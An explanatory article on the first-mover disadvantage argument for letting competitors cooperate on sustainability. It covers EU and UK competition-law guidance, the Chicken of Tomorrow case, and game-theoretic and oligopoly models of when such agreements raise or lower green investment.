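# The first-mover disadvantage argument for letting competitors cooperate on public benefits

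## What the first-mover argument claims and where competition law uses it

The first-mover disadvantage argument is a case for letting competing firms agree on things that competition law normally makes them decide alone. It concerns practices that benefit the public but raise a firm's costs, such as cleaner production or better treatment of farm animals. A firm that adopts such a practice before its rivals may lose business to them, so supporters of the argument conclude that rivals should be free to adopt it together. European competition authorities have taken up the argument in their guidance on sustainability agreements, which are agreements between competitors that pursue an environmental or social aim. Some AI companies now reason the same way about holding back their most capable models.

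If one of a town's four supermarkets decides to sell only higher-welfare chicken, from birds with more space and better living conditions, it will charge more because the birds cost more to raise. Some shoppers will pay the difference, but others will go to the three supermarkets that still sell ordinary chicken, and may do the rest of their weekly shopping there too. A manager who foresees this won't make the change, and neither will the managers of the other three. In the case known as the Chicken of Tomorrow, Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers proposed to act together instead.

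Laid out as a chain, the argument runs as follows:

1. The responsible practice costs more than the ordinary one.
2. Customers will not pay enough extra to cover the difference.
3. They can buy the ordinary product from a rival, and enough of them would.
4. Each firm foresees the loss, so no firm starts.
5. If the firms agreed to change together, customers would have nowhere cheaper to go and the practice would spread.
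6. No measure that restricts competition less, such as a label or an advertising campaign, would achieve the same.

The fifth step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Even if no firm will move alone, firms allowed to agree might still choose a weak standard or none.

Business-strategy writers use "first mover" for a firm that enters a new market early, and they ask whether it gains by doing so, for instance through a well-known name or loyal customers. The argument here is about a firm that raises its own standard in a market where it and its competitors already sell.

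### Externalities, free-riding and willingness to pay

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the purchase and the price does not reflect it. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) gives the example of a driver who enjoys a trip while other people put up with dirty air and noise without compensation. With chicken, the cost falls on the birds and on anyone who minds how the birds live.

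Free-riding means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Some shoppers free-ride by buying the cheaper product even though they care about the environment, counting on other people to make the better choice, according to *Environmental Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2021), a background paper by the secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Firms can also free-ride when a rival pays to teach the public about a greener product and they then sell to the people it taught.

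Willingness to pay is the most extra a customer would pay for a product made more responsibly. Analysts estimate it from surveys or from what people buy, and the two estimates often differ. If the better chicken costs €2 more and the average shopper would pay at most €1.20 extra, the second step of the argument holds, at least for the average shopper. If she would pay €2.50 extra, a supermarket could stock the better chicken without its competitors doing the same and still profit, unless something else prevented it.

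### Where the argument does its work in Article 101

The main EU rule on agreements between firms is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Price fixing and market sharing restrict it by object, so an authority need not measure their effects. For other agreements, the authority looks for appreciable harm to price, output, quality, choice or innovation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) make clear that a worthy aim does not by itself lift the prohibition. Four supermarkets that agree to stop selling ordinary chicken remove the cheaper product from the town, so they would very probably need an exemption.

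Article 101(3) provides one (US antitrust law has no written equivalent). The agreement must meet all four of these conditions:

- **Efficiency gains.** It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Commission reads this broadly enough to include less pollution.
- **Fair share.** Consumers of the product receive enough of the benefit to make up for the harm to them.
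- **Indispensability.** The firms could not reach the benefits without the restriction.
- **Residual competition.** The firms do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Firms use the first-mover argument to show that an agreement is indispensable. The Commission starts from the view that each firm should decide for itself how to be sustainable, and that the market will reward firms that supply sustainable products where customers want them. In that case an agreement is generally not indispensable, though it may still help firms reach the goal faster or more cheaply. Firms that want an exemption therefore have to explain why the market would not reward the firm that moves first, and a first-mover disadvantage is one such explanation.

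Under EU procedural law, whoever alleges an infringement must prove the restriction of competition, and the firms must then prove that they meet all four conditions. For indispensability, the Commission asks them to show that the agreement and each restriction in it are reasonably necessary, and that no less restrictive alternative is economically practicable. If the firms agree to sell only products that carry a certain label, they must show why the label alone would not be enough. Where the law already requires each firm to meet a target, they cannot claim that an agreement is indispensable for meeting it, but they may be able to justify an agreement that goes substantially further.

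The chicken figures show why it is hard to meet both the indispensability and fair-share conditions. If shoppers would pay €1.20 for the better chicken, the agreement looks indispensable, but each buyer pays €2 for something worth €1.20 to her. The supermarkets would have to find another 80 cents of benefit for those same shoppers. If shoppers would pay €2.50, they come out ahead, but the Commission will ask why no supermarket sold them the chicken without an agreement.

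One way firms can still justify an agreement to the Commission is by showing that customers misjudge their own interest. In the Commission's hypothetical example, all the makers of washing machines agree to phase out their least efficient models, which account for about 35% of sales. People who used to buy those models pay at least €40 to €70 more, and the average buyer recovers the money within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills. The industry had already tried and failed to shift demand by advertising, which is its evidence that a milder measure would not work. The Commission presents this agreement as one that qualifies for exemption. It is hardly a first-mover case, though, because the manufacturers already sell efficient machines and the justification is that buyers give too little weight to their future bills.

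Another option is to count collective benefits, which reach a wider public that includes the customers. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Buyers of clothes made from sustainably grown cotton mostly live far from the fields, so the Commission would count the water and fertiliser saved there only to the extent that those buyers would pay for it. Chicken welfare looks more like the cotton case because the birds are not consumers of the product, so their welfare would count mainly through what shoppers are willing to pay.

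An agreement that includes farmers may face an easier test under Article 210a, a separate EU exemption for sustainability agreements in food and farming. Article 210a keeps the indispensability condition but drops the requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, according to Mondaq's *New EU antitrust guidelines for food agri sustainability agreements*.

### The wording of the official texts

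The Commission, the CMA and the OECD secretariat have all written about first-mover disadvantage, and they do not all describe the same loss.

The European Commission's *Draft revised horizontal Guidelines* (2022) introduced the term in paragraph 584. The Commission wrote that an agreement may be necessary to prevent "free-riding on the investments required" for promoting a sustainable product and educating consumers, and added in brackets that this meant overcoming "the so-called 'first mover disadvantages'". The passage concerns the first mover's marketing costs and does not mention customers who leave because the product itself is more expensive.

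Maarten Pieter Schinkel, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, complained that the Commission's draft used the term "first-mover disadvantage" only once and did not define it. In his *Response to the public consultation of the "draft revised Horizontal Guidelines"* (2022), he wrote that a true first-mover disadvantage requires a large spillover, meaning a benefit that one firm's effort gives to its rivals for free. The firm must also earn back too little to cover its costs. Schinkel accepted that competition could then keep firms from moving first and that an agreement might solve this, but he found it hard to think of "even mildly convincing examples" in practice. A firm that makes greener products popular also earns a reputation for doing it first, and he expected this first-mover advantage, a familiar idea in business strategy, to bring in at least enough to pay for the effort.

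The final guidelines of 2023 partly address his complaint. At paragraph 566 the Commission now accepts that an agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase", and a footnote gives an example. One company pays to make consumers aware of the quality of a new sustainable product, and its competitors then bring out their own sustainable versions, for which demand already exists, without paying for the launch. Another footnote, relevant to the squeeze described above, says that customers' willingness to pay does not by itself defeat a claim of indispensability, because an agreement may still be needed to overcome a first-mover disadvantage. This is consistent if the disadvantage is a spillover, because customers then pay the rivals as well as the firm that won them over.

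In Britain the CMA described something closer to the supermarket's problem. Paragraph 1.8 of its February 2023 draft concerns a firm that would be at a disadvantage if it switched to "a more sustainable but costlier input" and its competitors did not. As a result, the CMA wrote, "no firms have the incentive to switch without some form of collaboration". It called this a "coordination failure". Economists, however, use "coordination game" for situations in which each firm would switch if it expected the others to, and "prisoner's dilemma" for those in which each would prefer to hold back even then. The CMA published the final Green Agreements Guidance on 12 October 2023. It largely kept the draft's structure and content and added detail and examples, according to a law firm's summary, HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023). As of March 2026, the CMA's publication page,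 *Environmental sustainability agreements* (2023), listed no later update.

In 2021 the OECD secretariat had given much the same account as the CMA, writing that companies will not invest in greener production "if they fear they will be undercut by their rivals". It added that some shoppers value the greener product but still buy the cheaper one, and that they would choose the greener one if the cheaper one were unavailable, or if they believed enough other people were making the same sacrifice for it to matter. On this view, an agreement could give people something they want but cannot get by shopping individually.

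The two accounts imply different durations and scopes for an agreement. If the problem is a spillover from advertising, firms need to share the cost of a launch, and the case for the agreement lapses once the public knows the product. Undercutting remains a problem for as long as the difference in cost does, and an agreement to prevent it has to bind nearly every firm. The Commission discusses undercutting under collective benefits, without calling it a first-mover disadvantage. It accepts that firms may need an agreement to phase out a polluting technology where consumers will not pay for a green but costly one. It also warns that if only two of ten washing-machine makers gave up their polluting models, customers could buy from the other eight.

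UK firms may find it easier to satisfy the fair-share condition when their agreement concerns the climate. According to *Green agreements guidance*, the CMA's short summary of the rules, the benefits to all UK consumers may then count, not only those to buyers of the product.

### The safe harbour for standards

Firms do not need to meet the exemption test if their agreement does not appreciably restrict competition. For sustainability standards, such as a fair-trade label or a limit on packaging, paragraph 549 of the Commission's final guidelines sets out a "soft safe harbour" with six conditions. The process of writing the standard must be transparent and open to all interested competitors. Firms must be free not to take part, and participants must be free to exceed the standard. Participants may not exchange sensitive commercial information beyond what the standard requires. Firms that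 stayed out must be able to join later. Finally, either the standard must not lead to a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants' combined share must not exceed 20% of any market that the standard affects. A standard that fails any of these conditions is not presumed illegal, but it needs an individual assessment.

Within the safe harbour, participants may bind one another to the standard as a minimum. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) welcomed this as a "step change" for firms worried about first-mover disadvantages. However, the safe harbour in the 2022 draft excluded any standard that would raise prices significantly. HSF Kramer's *Commission publishes draft guidance on sustainability agreements* (2022) observed that competitors want to cooperate because costs are high, so such a safe harbour would be of limited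 use. The Commission then added a 20% market-share test as an alternative to the price condition, but it still did not say how firms should judge whether a price rise is significant, which the law firm Slaughter and May criticised.

Schinkel also worried that, under the draft, firms could agree on a low standard to save money. None of them would then want to exceed it, so the freedom to do so would achieve little, and a system for monitoring compliance might help them enforce the low standard on one another. The final guidelines no longer require such a system, though the Commission still counts it in an agreement's favour.

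The safe harbour is of little help to the four supermarkets. Together they sell all the chicken in town, far above the 20% limit, so to qualify they would have to keep the price from rising significantly, and the higher price is what stopped them from acting alone. Two small chains that together sell less than 20% could bind each other to the better chicken at any price, and their customers could still go elsewhere. A standard that covers most of a market is less likely to break competition law when the responsible practice adds little to the final price. In another of the Commission's hypothetical examples, 85% of the clothing sold in the EU carries a label that guarantees minimum wages for textile workers. Wages are such a small part of the shop price that the label's estimated effect on it ranges from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 0.8%, and the Commission concludes that Article 101(1) does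 not apply.

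## Economic models: when the first firm to act loses by it

A firm's loss from moving first depends on what its rivals do next, and economists usually set out such situations in a table of profits. Suppose that two firms each earn 10 from selling an ordinary, "brown" product, and that either could switch to a greener product that costs more to make. The table gives made-up profits for each of the four combinations of choices.

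| Situation | Firm that is green alone | Its brown rival | Each firm if both are green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition suffices | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Coordination game | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 14 | 12 |
| Joint loss | 7 | 11 | 9 |

When competition is enough to make both firms go green, a firm that does so alone raises its profit from 10 to 12, so one of the two will do it. Its rival's profit then falls to 8 but recovers to 11 if it follows, so both go green without an agreement.

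In the coordination game, going green alone costs a firm 3, and neither firm switches while it expects the other to stay put. Yet a firm whose rival has switched does better by following, because 12 is more than 11. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and where the firms end up depends on what each believes about the other. With these figures a firm should switch only if it thinks its rival at least 75% likely to switch too. (At exactly 75%, either choice brings it 10.75 on average.)

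The prisoner's dilemma differs from this in one payoff. A firm that stays brown beside a green rival earns 14, perhaps because it picks up customers who object to the rival's higher price. Staying brown therefore earns more whether the rival goes green (14 against 12) or stays brown (10 against 7). Both firms stay brown and earn 10 each, although each would earn 12 if both went green.

In the last row, each firm earns 9 if the whole market goes green. Firms that understood this would not sign a green agreement unless it benefited them in some other way.

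The lone green firm earns 7 in three of the four rows. A firm that tried the greener product and lost money has shown that it cannot move alone, but not that an agreement would help or what kind would be needed.

Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* (2021) starts with two brown firms that earn 50 each. If one goes green, it falls to 25 and its rival rises to 60. If both go green, they earn 50 each again. The paper points out that the firms earn 100 in total if they coordinate, instead of the 85 they earn if only one goes green. But they were already earning 100 in total when both were brown, so they gain nothing by agreeing, and each could then make another 10 by breaking the agreement. The table is therefore neither a coordination game nor, strictly, a prisoner's dilemma.

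Oxera then conceded that this table assumes firms would want to coordinate. If customers do not cover the full cost of the greener product, the profit when both firms are green might be only 30, and then both prefer to stay as they are. The article calls this the "virtue-signalling" outcome, since the firms can blame competition law for a choice they would have made anyway. In a further table, the greener product wins so many customers that competition drives both firms to adopt it, though both earn less as a result. Lowering the last figure in the "competition suffices" row from 11 to 9 has the same effect. Firms in this position would use permission to coordinate to agree to stay brown.

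### What the agreement would have to contain

Paha (2023), in *Sustainability Agreements and First Mover Disadvantages*, modelled two firms whose managers decide whether to adopt a sustainable technology or product, and identified when a firm loses by going green first. How an agreement can help depends on the kind of game these conditions create. In a coordination game, the agreement may only need to let the managers settle on the greener option. In a prisoner's dilemma, Paha concludes, it must be structured like a hardcore cartel, in which competitors fix prices, limit output or divide up customers.

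Each member of a price cartel could earn more by quietly undercutting the rest, so the members have to watch one another and make cheating unprofitable. A green agreement in a prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness, because each signatory can raise its profit from 12 to 14 by bringing the brown product back. If the other firm then switches to the brown product for good, the cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. That threat alone is enough if firms notice cheating within a year and value next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. Carrozzo and Manfredi, of the universities of Bologna and Pisa, argue that sustainability games will mostly be prisoner's dilemmas where short-term interests play a part, and that cooperation can then come only from dealings over a long period.

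This matters for indispensability because the Commission asks firms to justify each restriction as well as the agreement as a whole. Firms in a coordination game need little more than confidence in one another. They could announce a common date, or each could promise to switch if the other does. Fines or an agreement without an end date would be hard to justify, since a firm that returned to the brown product would reduce its own payoff from 12 to 11. This case fits well with the Commission's description of an agreement that is necessary "in an initial phase".

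Such firms may not need to talk to each other. If one of them switches publicly, in a way that is hard to undo, its rival's best response is to follow. Suppose the rival needs a year to convert its factory. The leader loses 3 in that year and then gains 2 a year, so it is ahead after two and a half years. An authority could reasonably ask why no firm has tried this, and the firms should have to explain. The leader may be unable to finance the first year's loss, for example, or there may be ten rivals, none of which will follow until most of the others have.

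In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement has to be binding and last as long as the brown product is cheaper to make. Firms have their strongest case here that a restriction is necessary, but they need the kind that competition authorities trust least. A loose pledge without monitoring would be easier to approve but would probably fail. The CMA's "costlier input" problem looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination game, because any firm that does not switch has a lasting cost advantage, although the CMA called it a "coordination failure".

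### Spillovers, and who receives them

In the conference presentation *Sustainability and Competition Policy*, Schinkel (2022) defined a true first-mover disadvantage as one that requires a spillover to rivals. The definition has two conditions. There must be a hurdle that no firm clears under competition because it would gain too little, and the result must be a stand-off that collaboration would help to overcome. Low willingness to pay does not meet these conditions on its own, and neither does a well-meaning chief executive.

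It makes a large difference whether rivals receive the spillover anyway or only if they go green themselves. In several of Oxera's examples, they receive it anyway. Since about 2017 some Swedish travellers have felt *flygskam*, or shame about flying, and an airline that cleaned up its operations would improve the reputation of all airlines. Firms might also want to prevent clumsy regulation, such as the French plan to ban domestic flights between cities less than two and a half hours apart by train. And every business has some interest in avoiding catastrophic climate change.

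Benefits like these can turn a joint loss into a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row of the table, suppose that each firm that goes green spares both firms bad publicity worth 1.5. A lone green firm now earns 8.5 and its brown rival 12.5, and if both are green they earn 12 each. Both firms would gain from an agreement to go green, but each would still earn more by staying brown. An agreement produces a joint gain only if each switch is worth more than 0.5 to each firm, or 5% of its original profit. Bad publicity for a whole industry could plausibly cost a firm that much, but the climate damage it suffers from one competitor's emissions almost certainly does not.

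The Commission's example of a company that pays to launch a new sustainable product works differently, because competitors benefit only once they have a sustainable product of their own to sell. Suppose each firm would earn 12 from green products before paying for any publicity, and a publicity campaign costs 3. A firm that pays for the campaign alone ends up with 9, less than the 10 it started with, while the follower gets the full 12, so each waits for the other. If they split the bill, both end up with 10.5. But firms can split an advertising bill without restricting what anyone sells, so those that asked for a ban on the brown product on these grounds would be asking for more than they need.

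### Shared fixed costs

Some investments are too big for one firm, or wasteful to make twice. Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 10, and a pipeline costs 6 and adds 4 to the profit of each firm that uses it. A firm that builds one alone earns 8, while two firms that split the cost of one equally earn 11 each.

Oxera's *Ticking the boxes on a green self-assessment, and the risk of greenwashing* describes a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies, which Oxera had advised, to store carbon dioxide in empty gas fields under the North Sea. They planned a pipeline for 22 million tonnes a year as part of an investment of several billion euros. To start the project, they wanted to sell the first 5 million tonnes of capacity together and compete for the rest. Neither company could supply that initial capacity alone without considerable extra cost or delay. In June 2022 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers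 and Markets (ACM) gave its informal opinion that this restriction of competition was probably indispensable.

The argument works only where the firms share the cost. If each has to refit its own factory at a cost of 6, an agreement to refit together leaves each with 8. In *Sustainability agreements and antitrust*, a post on the blog Chillin'Competition, Schinkel (2021) asked why firms that coordinate their green efforts, but not their prices, would make investments that lose money. The argument seems not to apply to higher-welfare chicken, since most of the extra cost comes with each bird.

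Sharing a pipeline is not specific to sustainability either. Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2022), in *Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences for Sustainability*, observe that competition law already recognises shared fixed costs as a benefit, for example in research agreements. To find what might be special about sustainability, they examined how shoppers influence one another.

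### Green taste that spreads

In their model, a shopper cares about what other shoppers do. Let *S* be the share of all purchases that she expects to be green. Buying the green product gives her extra satisfaction and buying the brown one gives her discomfort, and both feelings grow with *S*. The two effects add up to the strength of the norm, *γ*. The green product is worth *γ* more to her, relative to the brown one, if she expects everyone to buy green than if she expects nobody to.

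Two firms each decide whether to pay a fixed cost *K* to offer the green product. They then set prices, and consumers buy. The green product's direct advantage, *v*, is its value to a buyer apart from the norm, minus its extra cost per unit. Small outside producers sell only the brown product. A share *M* of consumers chooses between the two firms, and the rest choose between one of the firms and the outside producers.

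Without the norm (*γ* = 0), the firms have only one stable outcome, apart from knife-edge cases, so there is nothing for them to coordinate. With the norm, a first-mover disadvantage can appear. Suppose the two firms share no customers (*M* = 0) and each serves half of the market. A firm that goes green alone expects only half of all purchases to be green, so it earns ½(½*γ* + *v*) before paying *K*. If the other firm goes green as well, the norm reaches full strength and each earns ½(*γ* + *v*) before paying *K*. When *K* lies between these two amounts, neither firm wants to go green first, but each would follow the other. This is a coordination game, and firms that are allowed to talk to each other will choose the green outcome.

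At the other extreme, the two firms compete for every customer (*M* = 1). If both go green, price competition passes the whole benefit to consumers and the firms earn what they earned before, less *K*, so they would rather both stay brown. Under competition they may still go green, because a firm that expects its rival to switch also expects to lose customers by staying brown. Permission to coordinate can prevent this greener outcome by letting the firms agree not to switch.

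Between the extremes, each firm gains *γ* + *v* on every customer it shares with the outside producers, and those customers make up (1 − *M*)/2 of the market. Setting this gain equal to *K* gives the point at which the firms change their minds:

*M*′ = 1 − 2*K*/(*γ* + *v*)

Below *M*′ the firms use their talks to go green, and above it they use them to stay brown. If the norm is worth 40 cents, the direct advantage is 20 cents and the investment comes to 20 cents for each consumer in the market, *M*′ is one third. Firms that fight each other for more than a third of all consumers would then agree on the wrong thing. (The formula applies only while both outcomes are stable, which holds for these amounts if a shopper's preference for one firm over the other is worth up to €1.)

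Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas (2023) state the condition more strictly in the published version of the article. Coordination helps if the firms compete very little with each other and the green product wins them enough new business, but it can backfire if they compete intensely and there is little business to win. This is hard to reconcile with the case against undercutting, which requires an agreement that covers nearly the whole market. The four supermarkets have no outside producers to take customers from, so in this model a group like theirs would coordinate on ordinary chicken. The 2022 version suggests BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen as a real example. Together they held more than 80% of Europe's premium car segment when the Commission examined their coordination to limit emission-cleaning technology.

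There is some evidence that the norm exists. When the ACM assessed the Chicken of Tomorrow, it asked 1,603 members of a consumer panel to choose between hypothetical chicken products, each described as bought by either a large or a small number of people. Inderst and colleagues reanalysed the answers. People valued the less animal-friendly chicken markedly less when the description said few others bought it, while popularity had a smaller effect on how much they valued the better chicken. So the norm seems to work mainly by making people embarrassed to buy ordinary chicken. But these were survey choices, and nobody had to pay for the chicken or be seen buying it.

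The model covers only cases where firms choose between two stable outcomes. If firms would otherwise abandon what they agreed to do, the agreement would have to be binding, and Inderst and colleagues warn that such far-reaching cooperation could increase the risk of collusion.

### Schinkel's doubts and the proponents' reply

Schinkel knew of the norm argument when he wrote to the Commission in 2022. In his *Response to the public consultation* he complained that supporters of sustainability agreements bring up first-mover disadvantages "time and again, and quite loosely", and rarely say what causes them. He granted that a pioneer may help consumers develop a taste for greener products, and that its competitors can then sell to those consumers. He thought it was an empirical question, to be settled case by case, whether the pioneer's own reputation would still make the effort worthwhile.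 The absence of reputation is a gap in the norm model, in which both firms choose at the same time and neither becomes known for having been first.

Schinkel had made the point more bluntly in 2021, when he asked how Procter & Gamble would benefit if Unilever cut its transport emissions by selling compressed deodorants first. A firm that cuts its pollution makes its competitors look worse by comparison. Spillovers are common in research because an invention gives competitors free ideas, but most green agreements concern production methods that everyone already knows.

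The post replied to *Sustainability agreements and antitrust* (Dolmans, 2021), published on the same blog. Maurits Dolmans, a competition lawyer, had argued that a first-mover disadvantage arises wherever customers do not pay enough for the damage a product causes and regulation has not fixed the problem. He accepted that some firms would abuse an exemption, and proposed testing whether each participant benefits in the long run when its rivals clean up. Internal company documents could help show this, and he would presume good faith where firms publish their agreement and open it to public scrutiny.

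Dolmans answered Schinkel's challenge in the comments. He wrote that dirty rivals would usually take more customers from a green firm than its greener product attracts. Asked to name a sizeable spillover, he cited avoiding long-term damage to the firms themselves, including from climate tipping points that threaten their existence. Schinkel replied that he would not expect companies to take full account of world problems so much bigger than they are.

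Schinkel is more convincing on the climate spillover, because one firm's share of the benefit from a rival's cuts is tiny. Dolmans's argument about lost customers is stronger. Undercutting can hold back a whole industry without any spillover in Schinkel's sense, as the brown firm's profit of 14 shows. An agreement could then leave all the firms better off, but only if they earn more when everyone is green. If customers will not pay for the greener product even when it is the only one on sale, the firms face a joint loss.

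Schinkel also pointed out that forming an agreement may be another first-mover problem. Someone has to organise the talks, and firms can understate their interest or join and then shirk. This is a serious worry in a prisoner's dilemma but matters less in a coordination game, where a firm that expects the others to switch has no reason to hold back.

The term still has no settled meaning. Galli and Santoni (2026) apply it to a legal asymmetry in which a firm that agrees with competitors to phase out a less sustainable input risks antitrust liability, while a firm that undercuts its greener rivals generally does not.

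### Telling the four situations apart

Schinkel thinks a competition authority should ask whether there is a real reason the industry hasn't gone green, whether the agreement would get it to do so, and whether the industry needs the agreement to stay green afterwards. Each question corresponds to a comparison between two figures in the table of profits.

If a firm that goes green alone earns less than before, no firm in the industry has a financial reason to go first. In 2018 Lidl tried selling only Fairtrade bananas in its German and Swiss shops. Its competitors did not follow, too few customers cared, and it brought the cheaper bananas back. Oxera calls this a clear first-mover disadvantage. The case is good evidence that going alone did not pay, but it does not show what the other supermarkets would have earned by joining in.

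Judging whether an agreement would help requires knowing how much profit firms make when all of them are green. The best place to measure this is a country or region where the law already imposes the standard on every firm. A lone firm's failure to raise its price is weak evidence of what a whole industry could do, because firms can usually pass on more of a cost that all their competitors share.

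Whether the agreement would have to be permanent and policed depends on how well a firm does if it stays brown while the others go green. Existing voluntary schemes offer some evidence, since most don't include every firm in the industry. If the outsiders' profits rise as the scheme grows, the industry is probably in a prisoner's dilemma, but if their profits fall and they ask to join, it looks more like a coordination game.

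Surveys of willingness to pay cannot replace these observations. Oxera sorts agreements by whether customers would pay a lot, something or almost nothing for the greener product. This helps to identify markets where competition suffices, but it does not distinguish a coordination game from a prisoner's dilemma. Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022) also point out in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms* that an agreement that makes green products normal can raise what everyone is willing to pay for them, so a survey taken beforehand may give too low a figure.

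Firms' attitudes to regulation are also evidence of which situation they face. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a law that also binds their rivals, because it would raise their profits from 10 to 12, while firms that face a joint loss should oppose it. An industry that asks for an exemption while lobbying against a mandatory standard therefore needs to explain the apparent inconsistency. Support for a law is weaker evidence than opposition, since a firm that can go green more cheaply than its competitors may back the law because it will hurt them.

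## Economic models: what competitors choose once they may agree

Firms that are allowed to cooperate still decide how much public benefit to provide, and they may agree to provide less than they did as competitors. Schinkel warned the Commission of this in 2022, based on a model he had built with Yossi Spiegel, an economist at Tel Aviv University.

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, gave two competing firms two decisions to make. Each firm first chooses how much to invest in the sustainability of its product. Then, having seen what the other invested, each chooses how much to produce. Firm 1 can sell its output at the price

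*p*₁ = *a* + *v*₁ − *q*₁ − *γq*₂

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two firms' outputs and *a* is the basic strength of demand. The sustainability of firm 1's product, *v*₁, is measured in money, as the amount it adds to what buyers will pay. The similarity of the two products, *γ*, lies between 0 and 1, and at values close to 1 buyers hardly care which firm they buy from. Each unit costs *k* to make. Reaching a sustainability level of *v* costs a firm a further *rv*²/2, however much it sells, so the first small improvement costs next to nothing and each further one costs more.

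Economists solve such a model backwards, starting with output. Once both investments are in place, firm 1 earns most by producing

*q*₁ = [2(*A* + *v*₁) − *γ*(*A* + *v*₂)] / (4 − *γ*²)

where *A* is short for *a* − *k*. A firm therefore sells more when its own product is greener and less when its rival's is. Looking ahead to this, each firm has two reasons to invest: buyers will pay more for its product, and the rival will cut back.

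### A case with numbers

Suppose that *A* is 100, *γ* is one half and *r* is 2. Competing firms then each invest up to a level of 27.1, where one more unit of sustainability would cost a firm about 54, roughly what it would earn. That unit would also reduce the rival's profit by about 14, which a firm deciding alone ignores. Two firms deciding together count that loss as a cost, so each invests only up to 19.0.

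The table shows the outcome for each kind of agreement. Buyers' gain (economists call it consumer surplus) is what the products are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

| What the firms agree on | Sustainability | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 1,850 | 3,878 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 1,905 | 3,401 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 1,852 | 2,963 |
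| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

Schinkel and Spiegel proved that the sustainability levels rank in the same order for all the values their model allows. The order also holds if the firms set prices instead of output, provided *r* is large enough.

The firms in this example would never agree to more sustainability than they choose as competitors. If they jointly raised sustainability to 33.3 and still competed on output, each would earn 1,733, compared with 1,850 without an agreement. The coordination between BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on emission-cleaning technology looks like an attempt to escape this kind of competition.

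### Agreements on output or price

An agreement on output has the opposite effect because it makes each customer more valuable. The margin between price and unit cost rises from 50.8 to 66.7, and the agreement gives more of the total output to the firm with the greener product, so the two firms compete harder on sustainability. Competition authorities tend to consider letting rivals coordinate their green efforts but not their prices or output, and Schinkel and Spiegel suggest that this policy may be misguided.

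Buyers lose heavily from the output agreement in the table. In 2017 Schinkel and Spiegel found that buyers could gain from one if the products were similar enough and investment cheap enough, because the greener products would attract enough extra demand to raise output. Their main analysis did not cover whether firms would want such an agreement. Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren (2022) examined this in *Production agreements, sustainability investments, and consumer welfare*, using a version of the model where greener production can also change the cost of each unit. They found that whenever buyers gain from an output agreement, the firms earn less than they would by competing.

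With *γ* at one half and unit costs unaffected, buyers gain from the output agreement only if *r* is below 0.87, while firms gain only if it is above about 1.98. (The table uses 2, so the agreement raises profit very little there.) If *r* is 0.8, the agreement lifts sustainability from 114 to 167 and output per firm from 85.7 to 88.9, so buyers are better off. But neither firm would sign it voluntarily, because the two spend so much trying to outdo each other that each firm's profit falls from 2,122 to 741.

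The fair-share condition protects buyers, but under it neither kind of agreement helps the environment, and one slightly harms it. Suppose an authority can measure buyers' gain exactly and insists that it stay at 3,878. Firms that agree on sustainability alone must then return to the competitive level of 27.1, so the agreement changes nothing. Firms that agree on output must each produce 50.8, as they did before. Investing no longer makes the rival cut its output, so they lower sustainability to 25.4.

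### The spillover threshold

The ranking can change if one firm's investment also helps to sell its rival's product, for instance because buyers credit the whole industry with it. Schinkel and Spiegel capture this by adding *sv*₂ to the price that firm 1 can charge, where *s* lies between 0 and 1. An agreement on sustainability alone then raises investment above the competitive level if

*s* > *γ*/2

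Above the threshold, a firm's investment helps its rival instead of hurting it. One more unit of *v*₁ now changes firm 2's output by (2*s* − *γ*)/(4 − *γ*²), which is negative below the threshold and positive above it. A firm deciding alone ignores this benefit to its rival, so above the threshold it invests less than the two would choose together.

In the example the threshold is one quarter, so for every euro that firm 1's effort adds to what buyers will pay for its own product, it must add more than 25 cents to what they will pay for firm 2's. At *s* = 0.4, competing firms reach a sustainability level of 26.3 and firms with an agreement reach 32.6. Their output also rises, so buyers gain too. Once *s* exceeds about 0.37, an agreement on sustainability achieves more than an agreement on output.

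Firms with nearly identical products are the most vulnerable to a cheaper rival, but they also face the highest threshold, close to one half. Schinkel (2022) added in *What is the business case for green?* that the threshold appears to stay the same with more than two firms. So a supermarket chain would need to believe that its better chicken raised the appeal of its competitors' chicken by almost half as much as it raised the appeal of its own. A strong social norm might have this effect, but a reputation that buyers attach to one chain would not. Schinkel and Spiegel did not estimate *s* for any real product.

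A physical spillover is easier to identify. When several firms fish the same stock, each can catch what the others leave, so an agreement to catch less can benefit them all.

### Managers who care

Some managers want to behave responsibly even when it is unprofitable. Schinkel and Leonard Treuren extended the analysis to include such motives and more than two firms in *Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024). They found that letting firms agree on their level of responsibility still lowers that level compared with competition. The agreement weakens both the firms' own motivation to be responsible and their profit motive for it.

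In the same example, suppose each manager values a unit of her own firm's sustainability at 10, on top of any profit. Sustainability then rises from 27.1 to 33.5 under competition, and from 19.0 to 25.0 under an agreement. The increase is slightly smaller under the agreement, which still leaves sustainability well below the competitive level.

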